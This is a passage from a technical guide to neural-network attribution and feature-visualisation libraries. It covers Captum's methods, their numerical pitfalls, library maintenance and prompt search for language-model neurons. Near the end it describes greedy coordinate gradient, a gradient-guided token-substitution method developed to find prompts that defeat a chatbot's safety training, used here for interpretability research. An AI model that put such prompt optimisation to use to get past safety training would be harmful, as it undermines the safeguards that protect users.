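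The noise is probably the cause. *z*₂ is −0.044, just below zero, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.09, so it will often switch *h*₂ on. The gradient then changes from (−2, −3, −4) to (0, −3, −6), so *x*₁ gets less credit and *x*₃ gets more. Using more than the example's four noisy samples would make the average more stable, but it would still reflect the network's behaviour around the input as well as at it.

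### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT tries to get the benefit of integrated gradients from a single backward pass. It runs the input and the baseline through the network together. At each activation function it replaces the usual gradient with a multiplier:

*m* = (output − baseline output) / (input − baseline input)

The backward pass combines these multipliers as it would gradients, and each input's score is its final multiplier times *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ. This is the Rescale rule, the only DeepLIFT rule that Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* lists as available. With a zero baseline, the multiplier for the ReLU at *z*₃ is 3.149/3.149 = 1, and those for the inactive units are 0. The scores are again −0.592, −1.550 and −1.007.

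DeepLIFT and integrated gradients give the same attributions on this network because it has only one hidden layer. Each *z*ⱼ changes linearly as the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to its actual value, and the average slope of the ReLU over that change is the DeepLIFT multiplier. In a deeper network, the values reaching later layers no longer change linearly, so the two methods can differ.

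DeepLIFT is fast, but the software has to recognise every non-linear step. Captum's source code lists the activation modules it attaches hooks to, including ReLU, GELU, sigmoid, tanh and softmax, but not SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU. For an unlisted module, Captum uses the ordinary gradient and gives no error message. Suppose a network is a single SiLU, *x*/(1 + e⁻ˣ), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. The output rises from 0 to 1.76, but the gradient at 2 is 1.09, so the score would be 2.18 instead of 1.76. The convergence delta would show this error if the user requested it.

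tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, a tutorial for a package that analyses models of DNA, gives a realistic case. The model predicts where a protein binds, and a custom layer multiplies its outputs by their softmax. With that layer missing from the package's own list, the completeness errors for 20 baselines ranged from 0.66 to 1.40. Adding the layer to the list reduced them to about one ten-millionth.

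The same tutorial also describes a false alarm, in which Captum returned deltas between −2.3 and −3.8 for scores that agreed with tangermeme's. The user had supplied a custom function to adjust the scores for DNA, and Captum applied it before checking the total. Without the function, the deltas were close to zero. A large delta is therefore worth investigating, but it doesn't prove that the scores are wrong.

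DeepLIFT fails more obviously when a model reuses a module. Some programmers define one ReLU module and call it after several layers, which doesn't change the model's predictions. But DeepLIFT's hook stores the module's input and output during the forward pass, so each call overwrites the values from the previous one. The backward pass deletes the stored values after using them once, so it stops with an error when it reaches the module again. Defining a separate ReLU for each use prevents the error.

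Activation functions called directly, without a module, have also been a problem for DeepLIFT because there is nothing to attach a hook to. The FAQ warns that DeepLIFT does not work properly with them, but the source code on Captum's website now intercepts many such calls, including ReLU, GELU and softmax, so support depends on the version. DeepLIFT still does not support PyTorch's built-in recurrent layers, because Captum cannot access the activation functions inside them.

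Captum also includes guided backpropagation and the deconvnet of Zeiler and Fergus, which depend on hooks too. Both methods change the backward pass at each ReLU so that only positive gradients continue, so they make little sense for a network without ReLUs.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which VITAL uses to weight activations, works back from the output score one layer at a time. The basic rule, as Julia-XAI's *API Reference* gives it, is

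*R*ⱼ = Σᵢ [*w*ᵢⱼ*a*ⱼ / (Σₗ *w*ᵢₗ*a*ₗ + *b*ᵢ)] *R*ᵢ

Here *a*ⱼ is the activation of unit *j*, *w*ᵢⱼ is its weight in unit *i* of the next layer, *b*ᵢ is that unit's bias (a constant added to the sum), and *R* is relevance. Each unit in the lower layer receives a share of the relevance in proportion to its contribution to the sum. Captum's default, the epsilon rule, adds a small number to the denominator to avoid dividing by a value close to zero.

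LRP uses no baseline. It tries to divide up the output itself, which is −2.149 for the toy input. *h*₃ contributed −3.149 to that output and the bias contributed +1. The rule therefore assigns *h*₃ a relevance of

(−3.149 / −2.149) × −2.149 = −3.149

The first layer has no biases, so the inputs receive the same scores as before, −0.592, −1.550 and −1.007, but their sum differs from the output by 1. According to *LRP*, a documentation page for the R package innsight, the bias absorbs some relevance, so the scores usually add up to the output only approximately. Captum's *LRP* page mentions only the small number in the denominator as a reason for a gap. A user who relies on that page could mistake the effect of a bias for an error.

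The page also states that the scores add up to one, but Captum's source code multiplies them by the output before returning them. This matters when comparing LRP scores across images or with those from another library.

LRP needs a rule for every layer. Captum has default rules for linear layers, two-dimensional convolutions, batch normalisation and several kinds of pooling, and it can pass relevance through ReLU, tanh and dropout. Any other module causes an error unless the user supplies a rule. This is better than DeepLIFT's behaviour, which is to fall back to the ordinary gradient without warning. The modules without default rules include one-dimensional convolutions, as well as GELU and layer normalisation, which are standard in transformers. A rule determines how credit is shared, so two users who write different rules will get different maps from the same network.

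### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM produces a coarse heatmap from a convolutional layer, usually the last one. For channel *z* with activations *a*(*x*, *y*, *z*), it computes

*g*(*z*) = mean of ∂*F*/∂*a*(*x*, *y*, *z*) over all positions

*M*(*x*, *y*) = Σ *g*(*z*) *a*(*x*, *y*, *z*) over all channels

The software then stretches *M* to the size of the image. For the conv5 layer described earlier, the map is 13 by 13 and the image is 227 by 227 pixels, so each value covers a square about 17 pixels wide. Such a map may separate a dog from a ball but is too coarse to pick out an eye.

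Suppose a layer has two channels, with average gradients of 2 and −1. A position with activations (3, 1) scores 5, and a position with activations (0, 4) scores −4. The original method replaces negative values with zero, so the second position would disappear from the map. Captum's algorithm page includes this step, but Captum's source code leaves it off by default. A plot of the absolute values of the default scores would therefore make evidence against the class look almost as important as evidence for it.

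Averaging the gradient can also remove a channel from the map. If the channel raises the class score at the top of the image and lowers it equally at the bottom, its average gradient is zero.

Captum's Grad-CAM is written for layer outputs that have channels in a fixed position, followed by the image's height and width. Many vision transformers instead output a list of patches, each with a list of features. Captum's code would average over the features and add up the patches, returning one number per feature instead of a map, with no error message. To get a map, the user has to rearrange the output into a grid first.

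### Occlusion and Shapley sampling

Perturbation methods treat the network as a black box, so unusual activation functions and reused modules cause no trouble. Occlusion extends the sliding grey square of Zeiler and Fergus to any rectangle and baseline. At each position, Captum records

*A* = *F*(original input) − *F*(input with the rectangle replaced)

If several rectangles cover a pixel, Captum averages their scores. Sliding a 27-pixel square across a 227-pixel image in steps of 20 pixels takes 121 runs of the model, and a finer map takes many more.

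With a window one input wide and a baseline of zero, occlusion gives the toy inputs scores of −0.09, −1.55 and −1.01, which add up to −2.65 instead of −3.15. The missing −0.50 belongs to *x*₁. Setting *x*₁ to zero removes its contribution through *h*₃, which raises the output by 0.59. But it also raises *z*₂ from −0.04 to 0.25, which switches *h*₂ on and lowers the output by 0.50. Because *h*₂ offsets most of the change, removing *x*₁ alone makes it look unimportant. Integrated gradients did not capture this effect, because *h*₂ is inactive all along the integration path.

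Captum's infidelity metric measures this kind of mismatch. It perturbs the input, compares the change in output that the scores predict with the actual change, and averages the squared error. When *x*₁ is removed, integrated gradients predicts that the output will rise by 0.59, but it rises by 0.09, so the squared error is about 0.25. The result depends on the choice of perturbations, and small ones that leave *h*₂ inactive would give an error of zero.

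Shapley values deal with backups by considering every order in which the inputs could arrive. Starting from the baseline, the software adds the inputs one at a time and records how much each one changes the output. An input's score is its average change over all the orderings:

*A*ᵢ = average of [*F*(earlier inputs and *x*ᵢ) − *F*(earlier inputs only)]

The toy network's inputs can be added in six orders. Adding *x*₁ changes the output by −0.59 if it is added before *x*₃ and by −0.09 if it is added after. Each case occurs in three orders, so the Shapley value of *x*₁ is the average, −0.34. The scores from each method are below, with a zero baseline for the methods that use one.

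| Method | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, LRP | −0.59 | −1.55 | −1.01 | −3.15 |
| Occlusion, one input at a time | −0.09 | −1.55 | −1.01 | −2.65 |
| Shapley values | −0.34 | −1.55 | −1.26 | −3.15 |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values are both complete, but their attributions for *x*₁ differ by a factor of almost two. Both are computed correctly, but they average over different inputs. Occlusion is probably more useful for finding out what would happen if *x*₁ were missing.

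The number of orderings grows from six for three inputs to more than 3.6 million for ten. Shapley sampling uses a random selection of orderings and can treat each region of an image as a single input. With 100 regions and 25 orderings, it runs the network about 2,500 times. Running the method twice and comparing the scores is a better test of whether 25 orderings are enough than checking completeness, because the changes along any single ordering already add up to the full difference.

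Occlusion and Shapley sampling both feed the network artificial inputs, such as a photograph with grey rectangles or a few regions on a blank background, so their scores partly reflect how the network reacts to those inputs. Captum also includes feature permutation, which swaps values between the inputs in a batch. Each replacement is then a real value, but the method needs several inputs at once. LIME fits a simple model, usually linear, to the network's outputs for many altered copies of the input. KernelSHAP is a version of LIME with weights chosen so that the fitted model approximates Shapley values.

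The requirements below come mainly from Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix*, and those for LRP from the source code.

| Method | What it uses | Baseline | Runs of the model per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Gradient at the input | No | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients along a path | Yes | 1 forward and 1 backward per point |
| DeepLIFT | Hooks on activation functions | Yes | 1 forward, 1 backward, with the baseline alongside |
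| LRP | A rule for each layer | No | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| Grad-CAM | One convolutional layer | No | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Occlusion | Outputs only | Yes | 1 forward per window position |
| Shapley sampling | Outputs only | Yes | 1 forward per region per ordering |

### Credit for hidden units

The change of −3.149 can also be divided among the hidden units. Layer conductance does this by following the same path as integrated gradients and recording how much of the change passes through each unit:

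*C*ⱼ = ∫₀¹ (∂*F*/∂*z*ⱼ)(d*z*ⱼ/dα) dα

The first factor is the effect of the unit on the output, and the second is how fast the unit changes along the path. In the toy network, *z*₁ and *z*₂ stay negative, so they have no effect on the output. *z*₃ rises from 0 to 3.149 and has an effect of −1. The exact conductances are therefore 0, 0 and −3.149.

Captum's introductory page gives −3.0856 for that unit, with a convergence delta of 0.0630. Captum only approximates the integral. Its source code takes the change in each unit between neighbouring points on the path, multiplies it by the gradient at the earlier point, and adds up the products.

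The error is almost exactly one-fiftieth of 3.149, which may be because the software divided the path into 50 equal steps. The first step would then start at the baseline, where *z*₃ is exactly zero and PyTorch treats the slope of the ReLU as zero, so that step would contribute nothing. The page's second example input fits this explanation, with an error of 0.1084 out of 5.421. The current code uses unevenly spaced points by default and never evaluates the baseline, so a new run should be more accurate. Measuring the layer after the ReLU would also avoid the problem, because the output's slope with respect to *h*₃ is −1 everywhere.

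Completeness for a layer also requires every route from the input to the output to pass through that layer. In a ResNet, part of the signal bypasses the layers inside each block, so the conductances of one of those layers need not add up to the change in output, however many steps the software uses.

Captum's *Layer Attribution* page also describes simpler measures. Layer activation returns each unit's activation, and internal influence averages the gradient with respect to each unit along the path. For the third unit, these are 3.149 and −1. Conductance is near zero if either a unit's activation or its influence stays near zero along the path, even if the other is large.

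If a network uses the same layer several times, Captum's layer and neuron methods generally score only the last use. DeepLIFT raises an error in this case, but these methods don't, so the scores can look normal while leaving out most of what the layer did.

### Three separate questions

Captum groups its methods by the question they answer. For the toy input and a zero baseline, the exact answers are:

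| Question | Captum's name | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs matter to the output? | Primary attribution | *x*₁: −0.592, *x*₂: −1.550, *x*₃: −1.007 |
| Which hidden units matter to the output? | Layer attribution | *z*₁: 0, *z*₂: 0, *z*₃: −3.149 |
| Which inputs drive the hidden unit *z*₂? | Neuron attribution | *x*₁: −0.296, *x*₂: 0, *x*₃: +0.252 |

The last row applies integrated gradients to *z*₂ as if it were the output, a method Captum's *Neuron Attribution* page calls neuron integrated gradients. It shows that *x*₁ lowers *z*₂ and *x*₃ raises it, but *z*₂ has no effect on the output for this input. A heatmap of what drives a hidden unit is therefore not evidence that the unit affected the prediction.

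Neuron conductance measures how much of each input's effect on the output passes through one chosen hidden unit. Captum's page says it applies this to "the first neuron", but the code selects index 1, which is the second neuron, *z*₂, because Python counts from zero. For the page's second example input, about (0.689, 0.074, 0.867), *z*₂ is active, and Captum prints scores of 1.336, 0 and −1.681 for the three inputs. The score for *x*₁ is positive although *x*₁ suppresses the unit, because the unit itself lowers the output. Reading the scores as a measure of what activates the unit would therefore get both nonzero signs wrong.

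The second example also shows why the questions need separate answers. An input can greatly affect hidden units without affecting the output. Integrated gradients gives *x*₁ a score of exactly zero, which the introductory page describes as "no contribution from that particular feature". A hand calculation shows that *x*₁ raises the output by 1.377 through *z*₂ and lowers it by the same amount through *z*₃. Setting *x*₁ to zero leaves the output unchanged, so the score is correct for the output. But the same change raises *z*₂ from 0.18 to 0.87 and lowers *z*₃ from 5.07 to 3.69.

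Most of Captum's neuron methods accept a function in place of a unit number. A user can sum a whole channel, or take the dot product of a layer with a direction, and attribute the result to the inputs. Captum's source code contains a warning against doing this with neuron conductance, which also needs the gradient of the output with respect to a single unit.

### Why the scores do not name what a unit represents

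Layer attribution shows that a unit mattered, but not what it detects. The attribution also depends on which output is the target. The toy network's second output is 1 + *h*₂ + 2*h*₃, so for the same input the third unit contributes −3.149 to the first output and +6.297 to the second. The unit responds to the same things in both calculations, but the next layer weights it differently.

Neuron attribution comes closer because it connects a unit to the input. But its scores describe one input, and very different units can produce the same scores. In the toy network, *x*₁ contributes 2*x*₁ = 0.592 to *z*₃. Suppose another unit used 6.754*x*₁² instead. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients would give *x*₁ the same score for this input, but doubling *x*₁ would double its contribution to the first unit and quadruple its contribution to the second.

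With images, it is harder to infer a meaning from a location. If neuron attribution highlights a dog's face, the unit might respond to faces, to fur or to a pair of dark spots on a light background. GoogLeNet's channel 55 responds to both cats and cars, but for a photograph of a cat with no car in it, the scores could highlight only the cat. Attributions for many inputs can narrow the possibilities, as they did for Zeiler and Fergus's grass channel. Even then, someone has to propose "grass" as the description and test it on pictures of grass without the usual objects, and of those objects without grass.

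## Which libraries are maintained and what each supports

The version of Captum determines whether its DeepLIFT handles an activation function called without a module, so users of these libraries need to know how current their copy is. Four signs of maintenance take only a few minutes to check:

- a release in roughly the past 18 months
- support for current versions of Python and the framework
- a repository that its owner has not archived
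- official tutorials that still run

The 18-month limit is a judgement call. Captum went almost 16 months between versions 0.7.0 and 0.8.0, so a one-year limit would have wrongly classed it as unmaintained in early 2025.

Any one of these signs can mislead. Captum 0.9.0 accepts PyTorch 2.3 or later, so it will install alongside torch 2.15.0. But it came out six months before that version, so its developers cannot have tested the two together before releasing it. A recent change to a repository is also weaker evidence than a release, because most users install the released package and never receive the change.

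Popularity is a poor guide to whether a library is maintained. Lucid had 4,683 GitHub stars in January 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source projects, even though its owner had already archived it. Lucent, which runs on a current framework, had 623 stars a few months later.

### Lucid and the packages that followed it

Google created Lucid's repository on 25 January 2018, and it last changed on 6 February 2023. The repository is now archived and read-only, so nobody can report a new bug or submit a fix, and 85 issues remain open. Lucid's dependence on TensorFlow 1 is a more serious obstacle. TensorFlow 1.15, the last version, has packages only for Python 3.7 and earlier, so running Lucid on a new computer requires setting up an old Python environment first. That effort makes sense for reproducing a published image exactly, where unchanging code helps, but not usually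 for studying a new model, which will probably be in PyTorch.

Lucent is the obvious replacement, but descriptions of its status conflict. Its README, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Lucent*, describes the library as "still in pre-alpha phase", while its documentation describes the project as under active development. Both statements are undated, but the repository dates from May 2020, so the "pre-alpha" label is probably out of date. When Ecosyste.ms checked in April 2025, the latest change was from 21 March 2025 and there were 21 open issues. The March change is better evidence of activity than either label, but it may not have reached people who install *torch-lucent* with pip.

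Lucent also needs care with vision transformers. Its channel objective selects an index in the second dimension of a layer's output. In many vision transformers that dimension holds image patches instead of channels, so asking for channel 10 would maximise the average of all the features at one patch. Lucent would give no error, and the picture might look reasonable. Users can fix this by writing their own objective in a few lines of code, but Lucid's Fourier parameterisation still tends to produce too much fine texture in these models.

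Luna supports TensorFlow 2. Sparkier describes it as research code that is under active development and not ready for production, but this description is also undated, so it doesn't establish that anyone has worked on Luna recently. tf-keras-vis supports Keras, TensorFlow's high-level interface, and provides activation maximisation, saliency maps and Grad-CAM.

Xplique for TensorFlow 2 and Horama for PyTorch both include MACO, one of the newer constraints for deep networks. Fel, who helped develop MACO, also worked on both libraries, so they are the natural places to start for a vision transformer. Lucent and Luna were not designed around these newer constraints. Salesforce's OmniXAI offers feature visualisation among many other methods. Its PyTorch example uses VGG16, an older convolutional network, which the introduction wrongly calls a TensorFlow model. The mistake is trivial, but it is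 a reason to test the code on a familiar network before trusting the documentation.

### Captum's unreleased feature visualisation module

No released version of Captum appears to offer feature visualisation. Its list of algorithms includes no such method, and neither do the algorithm references published with version 0.9.0. The API reference covers attribution, metrics, concepts, influential training examples and robustness. The robustness tools come closest because they use gradients to alter an input, but they are designed to find a small change to a real input that makes the model fail.

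The absence is surprising because most of the code has existed for years. The README for Captum's `optim` module describes it as a continuation of the Lucid team's work. Ludwig Schubert, one of Lucid's developers, came up with the concept. Ben Egan and Swee Kiat Lim, who had also adapted Lucid for PyTorch as Lucent, developed it with help from Chris Olah and Narine Kokhlikyan.

The module copied Lucid's optimisation loop and added other features. An objective could apply to the model's activations or to any other stage of the process, including the image before or after the random transformations. A "circuits" component extracted the effective weights between neurons in non-adjacent layers. Another computed a dataset's colour correlations, so a user studying medical scans, for example, could replace the matrix that Lucid had taken from ImageNet.

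The developers kept this code on a separate branch named `optim-wip`, for "work in progress". Kokhlikyan merged a contribution into that branch on 15 May 2022 (GitHub, 2022). Eleven additions to the module that one contributor proposed from April to June 2022 were still open more than a year later (GitHub, *Pull requests*). They include tutorials on making parts of an image transparent and on visualising CLIP. The README directs readers to Captum's website for the module's documentation and tutorials, but the site's indexes list neither.

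Installing Captum from the branch instead of from a release would probably be a mistake for most purposes, because the attribution code would also date from about 2022. Lucent or Horama can run alongside a current copy of Captum, so the user can keep the newer attribution code.

### Captum's releases since 2022

Captum easily meets the release test, with twelve versions between September 2019 and April 2026. Each recent version fixed some things and broke others.

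According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum*, version 0.6.0, from December 2022, moved the hooks behind DeepLIFT, LRP and several other methods from a module's backward pass to individual tensors. This let the methods handle modules that overwrite their own input to save memory, and made Captum less dependent on module backward hooks, one version of which PyTorch has deprecated. The release also renamed or removed several arguments of the functions that trace predictions to training examples, so older scripts that used those arguments needed editing.

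Captum 0.7.0, from December 2023, introduced tools for attributing a language model's output to parts of its prompt. For image models, the most useful addition was an option in Grad-CAM to return a separate map for each channel instead of summing them. In the earlier two-channel example, the position that scored 5 had +6 from one channel and −1 from the other. With this option, a user would see both numbers and could tell that part of the layer counted against the class.

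Most of the substantial additions in version 0.8.0, released on 27 March 2025, concerned language models and training data. It extended prompt attribution to two more gradient-based methods, and made the perturbation methods faster by reusing parts of the model's earlier computation. It also added two implementations of influence functions, which score training examples instead of pixels. The influence of a training example *x* on a test example *z* is

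∇*L*(*x*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

where *L* is the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. The gradients are with respect to the model's weights, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The result estimates how much the loss on *z* would change if training had given *x* slightly less weight.

The exact version builds *H* in full, which is practical only for tiny networks or a small subset of the weights. For ResNet-18, which has about 11.7 million weights, *H* would have about 137 trillion entries. The faster version multiplies *H* by a series of vectors without ever building it, finds a subspace of, say, 200 dimensions, and keeps the 50 directions with the largest eigenvalues. Each example then becomes a list of 50 numbers, and the dot product of two lists approximates the influence of one example on the other. Because a method like this identifies particular training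 photographs, it could help with questions such as Google's guess about dumbbells and arms, though it only approximates what retraining would do.

Captum 0.9.0 came out on 17 April 2026 and, according to its package page, needs Python 3.10 and PyTorch 2.3 or later. The previous version's requirements are less clear, because its release notes list PyTorch 1.10 as dropped in one place and only versions before 1.10 as dropped in another. pip uses the requirements recorded in the package, so these are safer to rely on than the release notes.

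### Captum Insights and the broken tutorial

Captum Insights was an interactive notebook viewer. A user loaded a model and a set of images, chose an attribution method, and compared the heatmaps with the images and the predicted probabilities. The viewer could also filter the images, for example to show only those the model had misclassified, which made it quick to look for a pattern across many mistakes.

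Captum's developers announced in the 0.8.0 release notes that they planned to deprecate Insights in the next major release. They removed its code in February 2026, and 0.9.0 came out without it. Captum's page about the viewer still gives a command to launch an example, `python -m captum.insights.example`, but it works only with version 0.8.0 or earlier.

The removal of Insights broke the last part of an official PyTorch tutorial, *Model Understanding with Captum* (2021). The tutorial demonstrates integrated gradients, occlusion and Grad-CAM on a photograph of a cat, then finishes with Insights. Its installation instructions recommend the latest version of Captum. From 17 April 2026, anyone who followed them with pip got a version in which the Insights import failed.

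Part of the tutorial had already stopped working. It shows the cat photograph before any heatmap, passing `None` for the attribution scores because the photograph alone doesn't need them. gtsitsik explains in *Update Captum tutorial dependencies for Captum 0.8.0* that version 0.8.0 raises an error here because it tries to normalise the scores before checking whether they are needed. The error occurs near the start, just after the first calculation, so installing 0.8.0 restores Insights but does not make the whole tutorial run.

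Contributors began trying to repair the tutorial in May 2026. On 5 May, payal101 (2026), in *Revise Captum setup and remove visualization code*, proposed deleting the Insights section. gtsitsik proposed keeping it, pinning the version at 0.8.0, and passing an array of ones in place of `None`. Deleting the section seems better for a tutorial aimed at beginners, who would otherwise learn a tool that its developers no longer support. Keeping it is more useful to a team that already relies on Insights.

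The tutorial's dates were some warning of the problem. PyTorch last updated it on 19 January 2024 and last verified it on 5 November 2024, before Captum 0.8.0 and 0.9.0 were released. It also instructed readers to install Matplotlib 3.3.4, an old version of a plotting library, because of an incompatibility that Captum 0.7.0 had fixed a month before the last update. A tutorial can therefore be out of date even though it still runs, and its failure doesn't show that the library is poorly maintained.

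The version of Captum (Kokhlikyan and colleagues) that you get also depends on where you install it from. Installing with pip gives 0.9.0. Captum's home page recommends the PyTorch channel of conda, another package manager, but that channel stopped at 0.8.0. Anaconda's main channel has 0.9.0 builds for Python 3.10 to 3.14, while the newest version listed on conda-forge, a community channel, is 0.7.0. The "latest" versions from different sources can therefore be more than two years apart. Printing `captum.__version__` at the start of a notebook shows which version is in use.

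### Attribution outside Captum

tf-explain is a good example of a library that people still use but nobody seems to develop. Ecosyste.ms' *tf-explain* gives 4 February 2021 as the date of its latest version, 0.3.1. The undated record shows 8,572 downloads in a month, but no commits and no proposed changes in a year. Raphael Meudec made 153 of the 171 commits, so the project depended heavily on one person's time.

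The library offers plain gradients, gradients multiplied by inputs, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, occlusion and Grad-CAM. It also has "activations visualization", which displays how a layer responds to an existing image. This is easy to confuse with feature visualisation, but it does not generate an image.

tf-explain's most distinctive feature is that it can run during training. Keras calls it at regular points, and it saves a new heatmap for the same validation images each time. The heatmaps show whether a classifier that at first relies on the background later relies on the object. The installation example uses TensorFlow 2.6.0. TensorFlow has since switched to a rewritten version of Keras, so tf-explain may not work with a current release, despite its stated compatibility with TensorFlow 2.

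Several other libraries specialise in particular methods. Zennit implements LRP for PyTorch and gives the user more control over the rule for each layer than Captum does. iNNvestigate offers LRP and related methods for Keras models. SHAP computes approximate Shapley values for neural networks and other models, such as decision trees. pytorch-grad-cam covers many variants of Grad-CAM and lets the user supply a function that rearranges a vision transformer's patches into a grid, a step that Captum leaves to its users. Xplique provides both attribution and feature visualisation. Quantus calculates scores for comparing attributions from other libraries. All of these need the same four checks before a project depends on them, because a library can offer many methods without having been updated recently.

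### Comparison of the main packages

The table covers the general-purpose packages with the clearest records. "Change" means a change to the repository, which may not be in the released package.

| Library | Framework | Feature visualisation | Input attribution | Hidden-unit attribution | Vision transformers | Latest known release or change | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | PyTorch | No | Yes | Yes | Most methods; Grad-CAM and LRP need extra code | Release, 17 April 2026 | Maintained |
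| Lucent | PyTorch | Yes | No | No | Needs a custom objective | Change, 21 March 2025 | Uncertain |
| Lucid | TensorFlow 1 | Yes | No | In example notebooks | No | Change, 6 February 2023 | Archived |
| Luna | TensorFlow 2 | Yes | No | No | Unclear | Undated | Uncertain |
| tf-explain | TensorFlow 2 | No | Yes | Grad-CAM heatmaps only | Unclear | Release, 4 February 2021 | Inactive |

Users who apply Captum's DeepLIFT to a vision transformer should check the convergence delta, because attention multiplies activations together and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule has no special treatment for that.

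More recently, Captum's developers have worked on support for models that combine images and text. One tutorial divides a picture into regions, using either a grid or the segmentation model SAM 2, then hides regions to measure how much the model's written answer depends on them. A grid square that contains half a dog and half a ball gets one score for both. Segmentation avoids this, but it assumes that the model under study divides the scene the same way SAM 2 does.

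### What to install for each task

Captum 0.9.0, which can be installed with pip, is now a good starting point for input or hidden-unit attribution in PyTorch. It covers the widest range of questions, and its completeness checks catch some mistakes. Zennit is worth adding for a project that depends on LRP, because Captum has no default LRP rules for several layers that transformers use. For Grad-CAM on a vision transformer, pytorch-grad-cam is more convenient than Captum.

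For feature visualisation in PyTorch, Lucent suits GoogLeNet and similar convolutional networks, where Lucid's settings work well and there are many published images for comparison. Horama is a better first choice for a deep ResNet or a vision transformer because it includes MACO. In TensorFlow 2, Xplique supports both feature visualisation and attribution.

The older packages still have narrow uses. Someone who needs to reproduce a figure from *Feature Visualization* should run Lucid itself in an isolated environment with TensorFlow 1.15. A team that relies on Captum Insights can keep version 0.8.0 in a separate environment and use 0.9.0 for everything else. Starting a new project on either would create more work later.

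### The same name for different calculations

Two libraries can give different results for what looks like the same method. Lucid and Lucent both have an objective called `direction_neuron`, which visualises a direction at a single position. Lucid by default uses the dot product of the direction and the activations, while Lucent uses their cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between them.

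In the earlier example of the direction (0.6, 0.8), activations of (10, 0) had a higher dot product than activations of (3, 4) but have a lower cosine similarity, at 0.6 against 1. Lucid would therefore score (10, 0) higher, while Lucent would score (3, 4) higher. Both are valid, but a difference between their images would reveal nothing about the network. This mismatch is separate from the normalisation problem that Gorton found in Lucent's copy of InceptionV1, so a user who fixed only one of them would still get images that did not match.

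The name "SmoothGrad" is similarly ambiguous, and papers could use it for different calculations. The method averages scores over several copies of an input with random noise added. tf-explain applies it to plain gradients. Captum can apply it to almost any attribution method, and its introductory page combines it with integrated gradients. For the toy network, this combination gives the three inputs scores of −0.457, −1.549 and −1.089, so *x*₂ ranks first by magnitude. Averaging plain gradients would put *x*₃ first, because its gradient is always the largest.

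Captum's example averages only four noisy copies, so rerunning it with a different random seed could noticeably change the results, even in the same library.

Results can also change between versions of one library. Captum 0.6.0 fixed a bug that had changed the order of the concepts in TCAV's output. Before the fix, a user who read the scores by position could have assigned a score to the wrong concept. The same release made LRP stop with an error when a model uses a module more than once. Earlier versions had no such check, so old LRP heatmaps from such models are worth rechecking. To make a result reproducible, a paper needs to give the method's name, the library's version, the baseline, the number of samples and the random seed.

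## Inspecting transformers and language models

Lucid and its successors work by changing an image slightly, many times. A pixel's brightness can change from 0.50 to 0.51, and the result is still an image. Text cannot be changed this gradually, because a language model first divides it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A token can only be changed by replacing it with another, such as "cat" with "dog".

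A language model's input is made of discrete tokens, but the model looks up a list of numbers for each token, its embedding, and everything after that is continuous. Most language models are transformers, which keep a running vector at each token's position, the residual stream, and add to it at every layer. Attention layers move information between positions, and the layers between them contain neurons that process each position separately. Because these steps are continuous, the gradient of a neuron's activation with respect to the embeddings is easy to compute. But when the software adjusts an embedding by following that gradient, the result no longer matches any token. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) notes that replacing it with the nearest real token can leave the activation low.

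### Searching for prompts

Current methods use the gradient to suggest replacement tokens, then test the suggestions. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, explain the trick that makes this possible. Looking up an embedding gives the same result as multiplying the embedding table by a "one-hot" list, which has a 1 for the chosen token and a 0 for every other. A lookup has no gradient, but a multiplication does. If **g** is the gradient with respect to the embedding at one position, the estimated effect of replacing a token with embedding **w** by one with embedding **w**′ is

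(**w**′ − **w**) · **g**

One backward pass gives this estimate for every token in the vocabulary at every position.

The estimate can be badly wrong because tokens' embeddings may be far apart. Suppose that embeddings are single numbers, the current token's is 0, and a neuron's activation is *x* − *x*². The slope at 0 is 1, so the estimated gain is 0.5 for a token at 0.5 and 3 for a token at 3. The actual changes are +0.25 and −6. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a method developed to find prompts that defeat a chatbot's safety training, therefore runs the model on a sample of the most promising replacements, keeps the best prompt and repeats.

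GCG on its own usually produces gibberish, the textual counterpart of the noise in unconstrained images. Thompson and colleagues extended it into evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO), which maximises

*a*(*t*) − λ *C*(*t*)

where *a*(*t*) is the activation for the prompt *t*. *C*(*t*) is the prompt's cross-entropy, the average of −log *p* over its tokens, where *p* is the probability that a language model gives each token after the ones before it. Ordinary text has a low cross-entropy and gibberish a high one. The best λ varies from one neuron to another, so EPO keeps eight prompts and gives each a different λ, from 0.1 to 10. At each of 300 steps it tries 32 variants of every prompt, or about 77,000 variants in all, which takes some 200 seconds on one graphics processor.

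The paper's main example is a neuron in layer 10 of Pythia-12B, an open language model. The neuron responds to "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo". One fairly natural prompt ending in "so for example" reached an activation of 7.34 with a cross-entropy of 3.48. A garbled one ending in "example" reached 10.16 with a cross-entropy of 8.16. EPO selects the garbled prompt when λ, the weight on cross-entropy, is below about 0.6 and the natural one when it is above. The search also showed that the neuron responds to the misspelling "exmaple" and to combinations such as "ie for example", which rarely occur in real text.

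Across 60 runs from different random prompts, this neuron's highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Many unrelated prompts activate it at levels up to 5, but above that level nearly all the prompts concern examples. Someone whose only run reached 2.4 could easily have misidentified what the neuron responds to. A neuron in layer 3 remained hard to interpret even at its highest activations, which came from list numbering, the word "depending" and words such as "modules".

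EPO outperforms a search through real text mainly when it can use unusual prompts. Thompson and colleagues compared the two on random directions in the residual stream. With no limit on cross-entropy, EPO found stronger activations than a scan of 100 million tokens. When they allowed only prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, roughly the upper end for real text of that length, the scan did slightly better.

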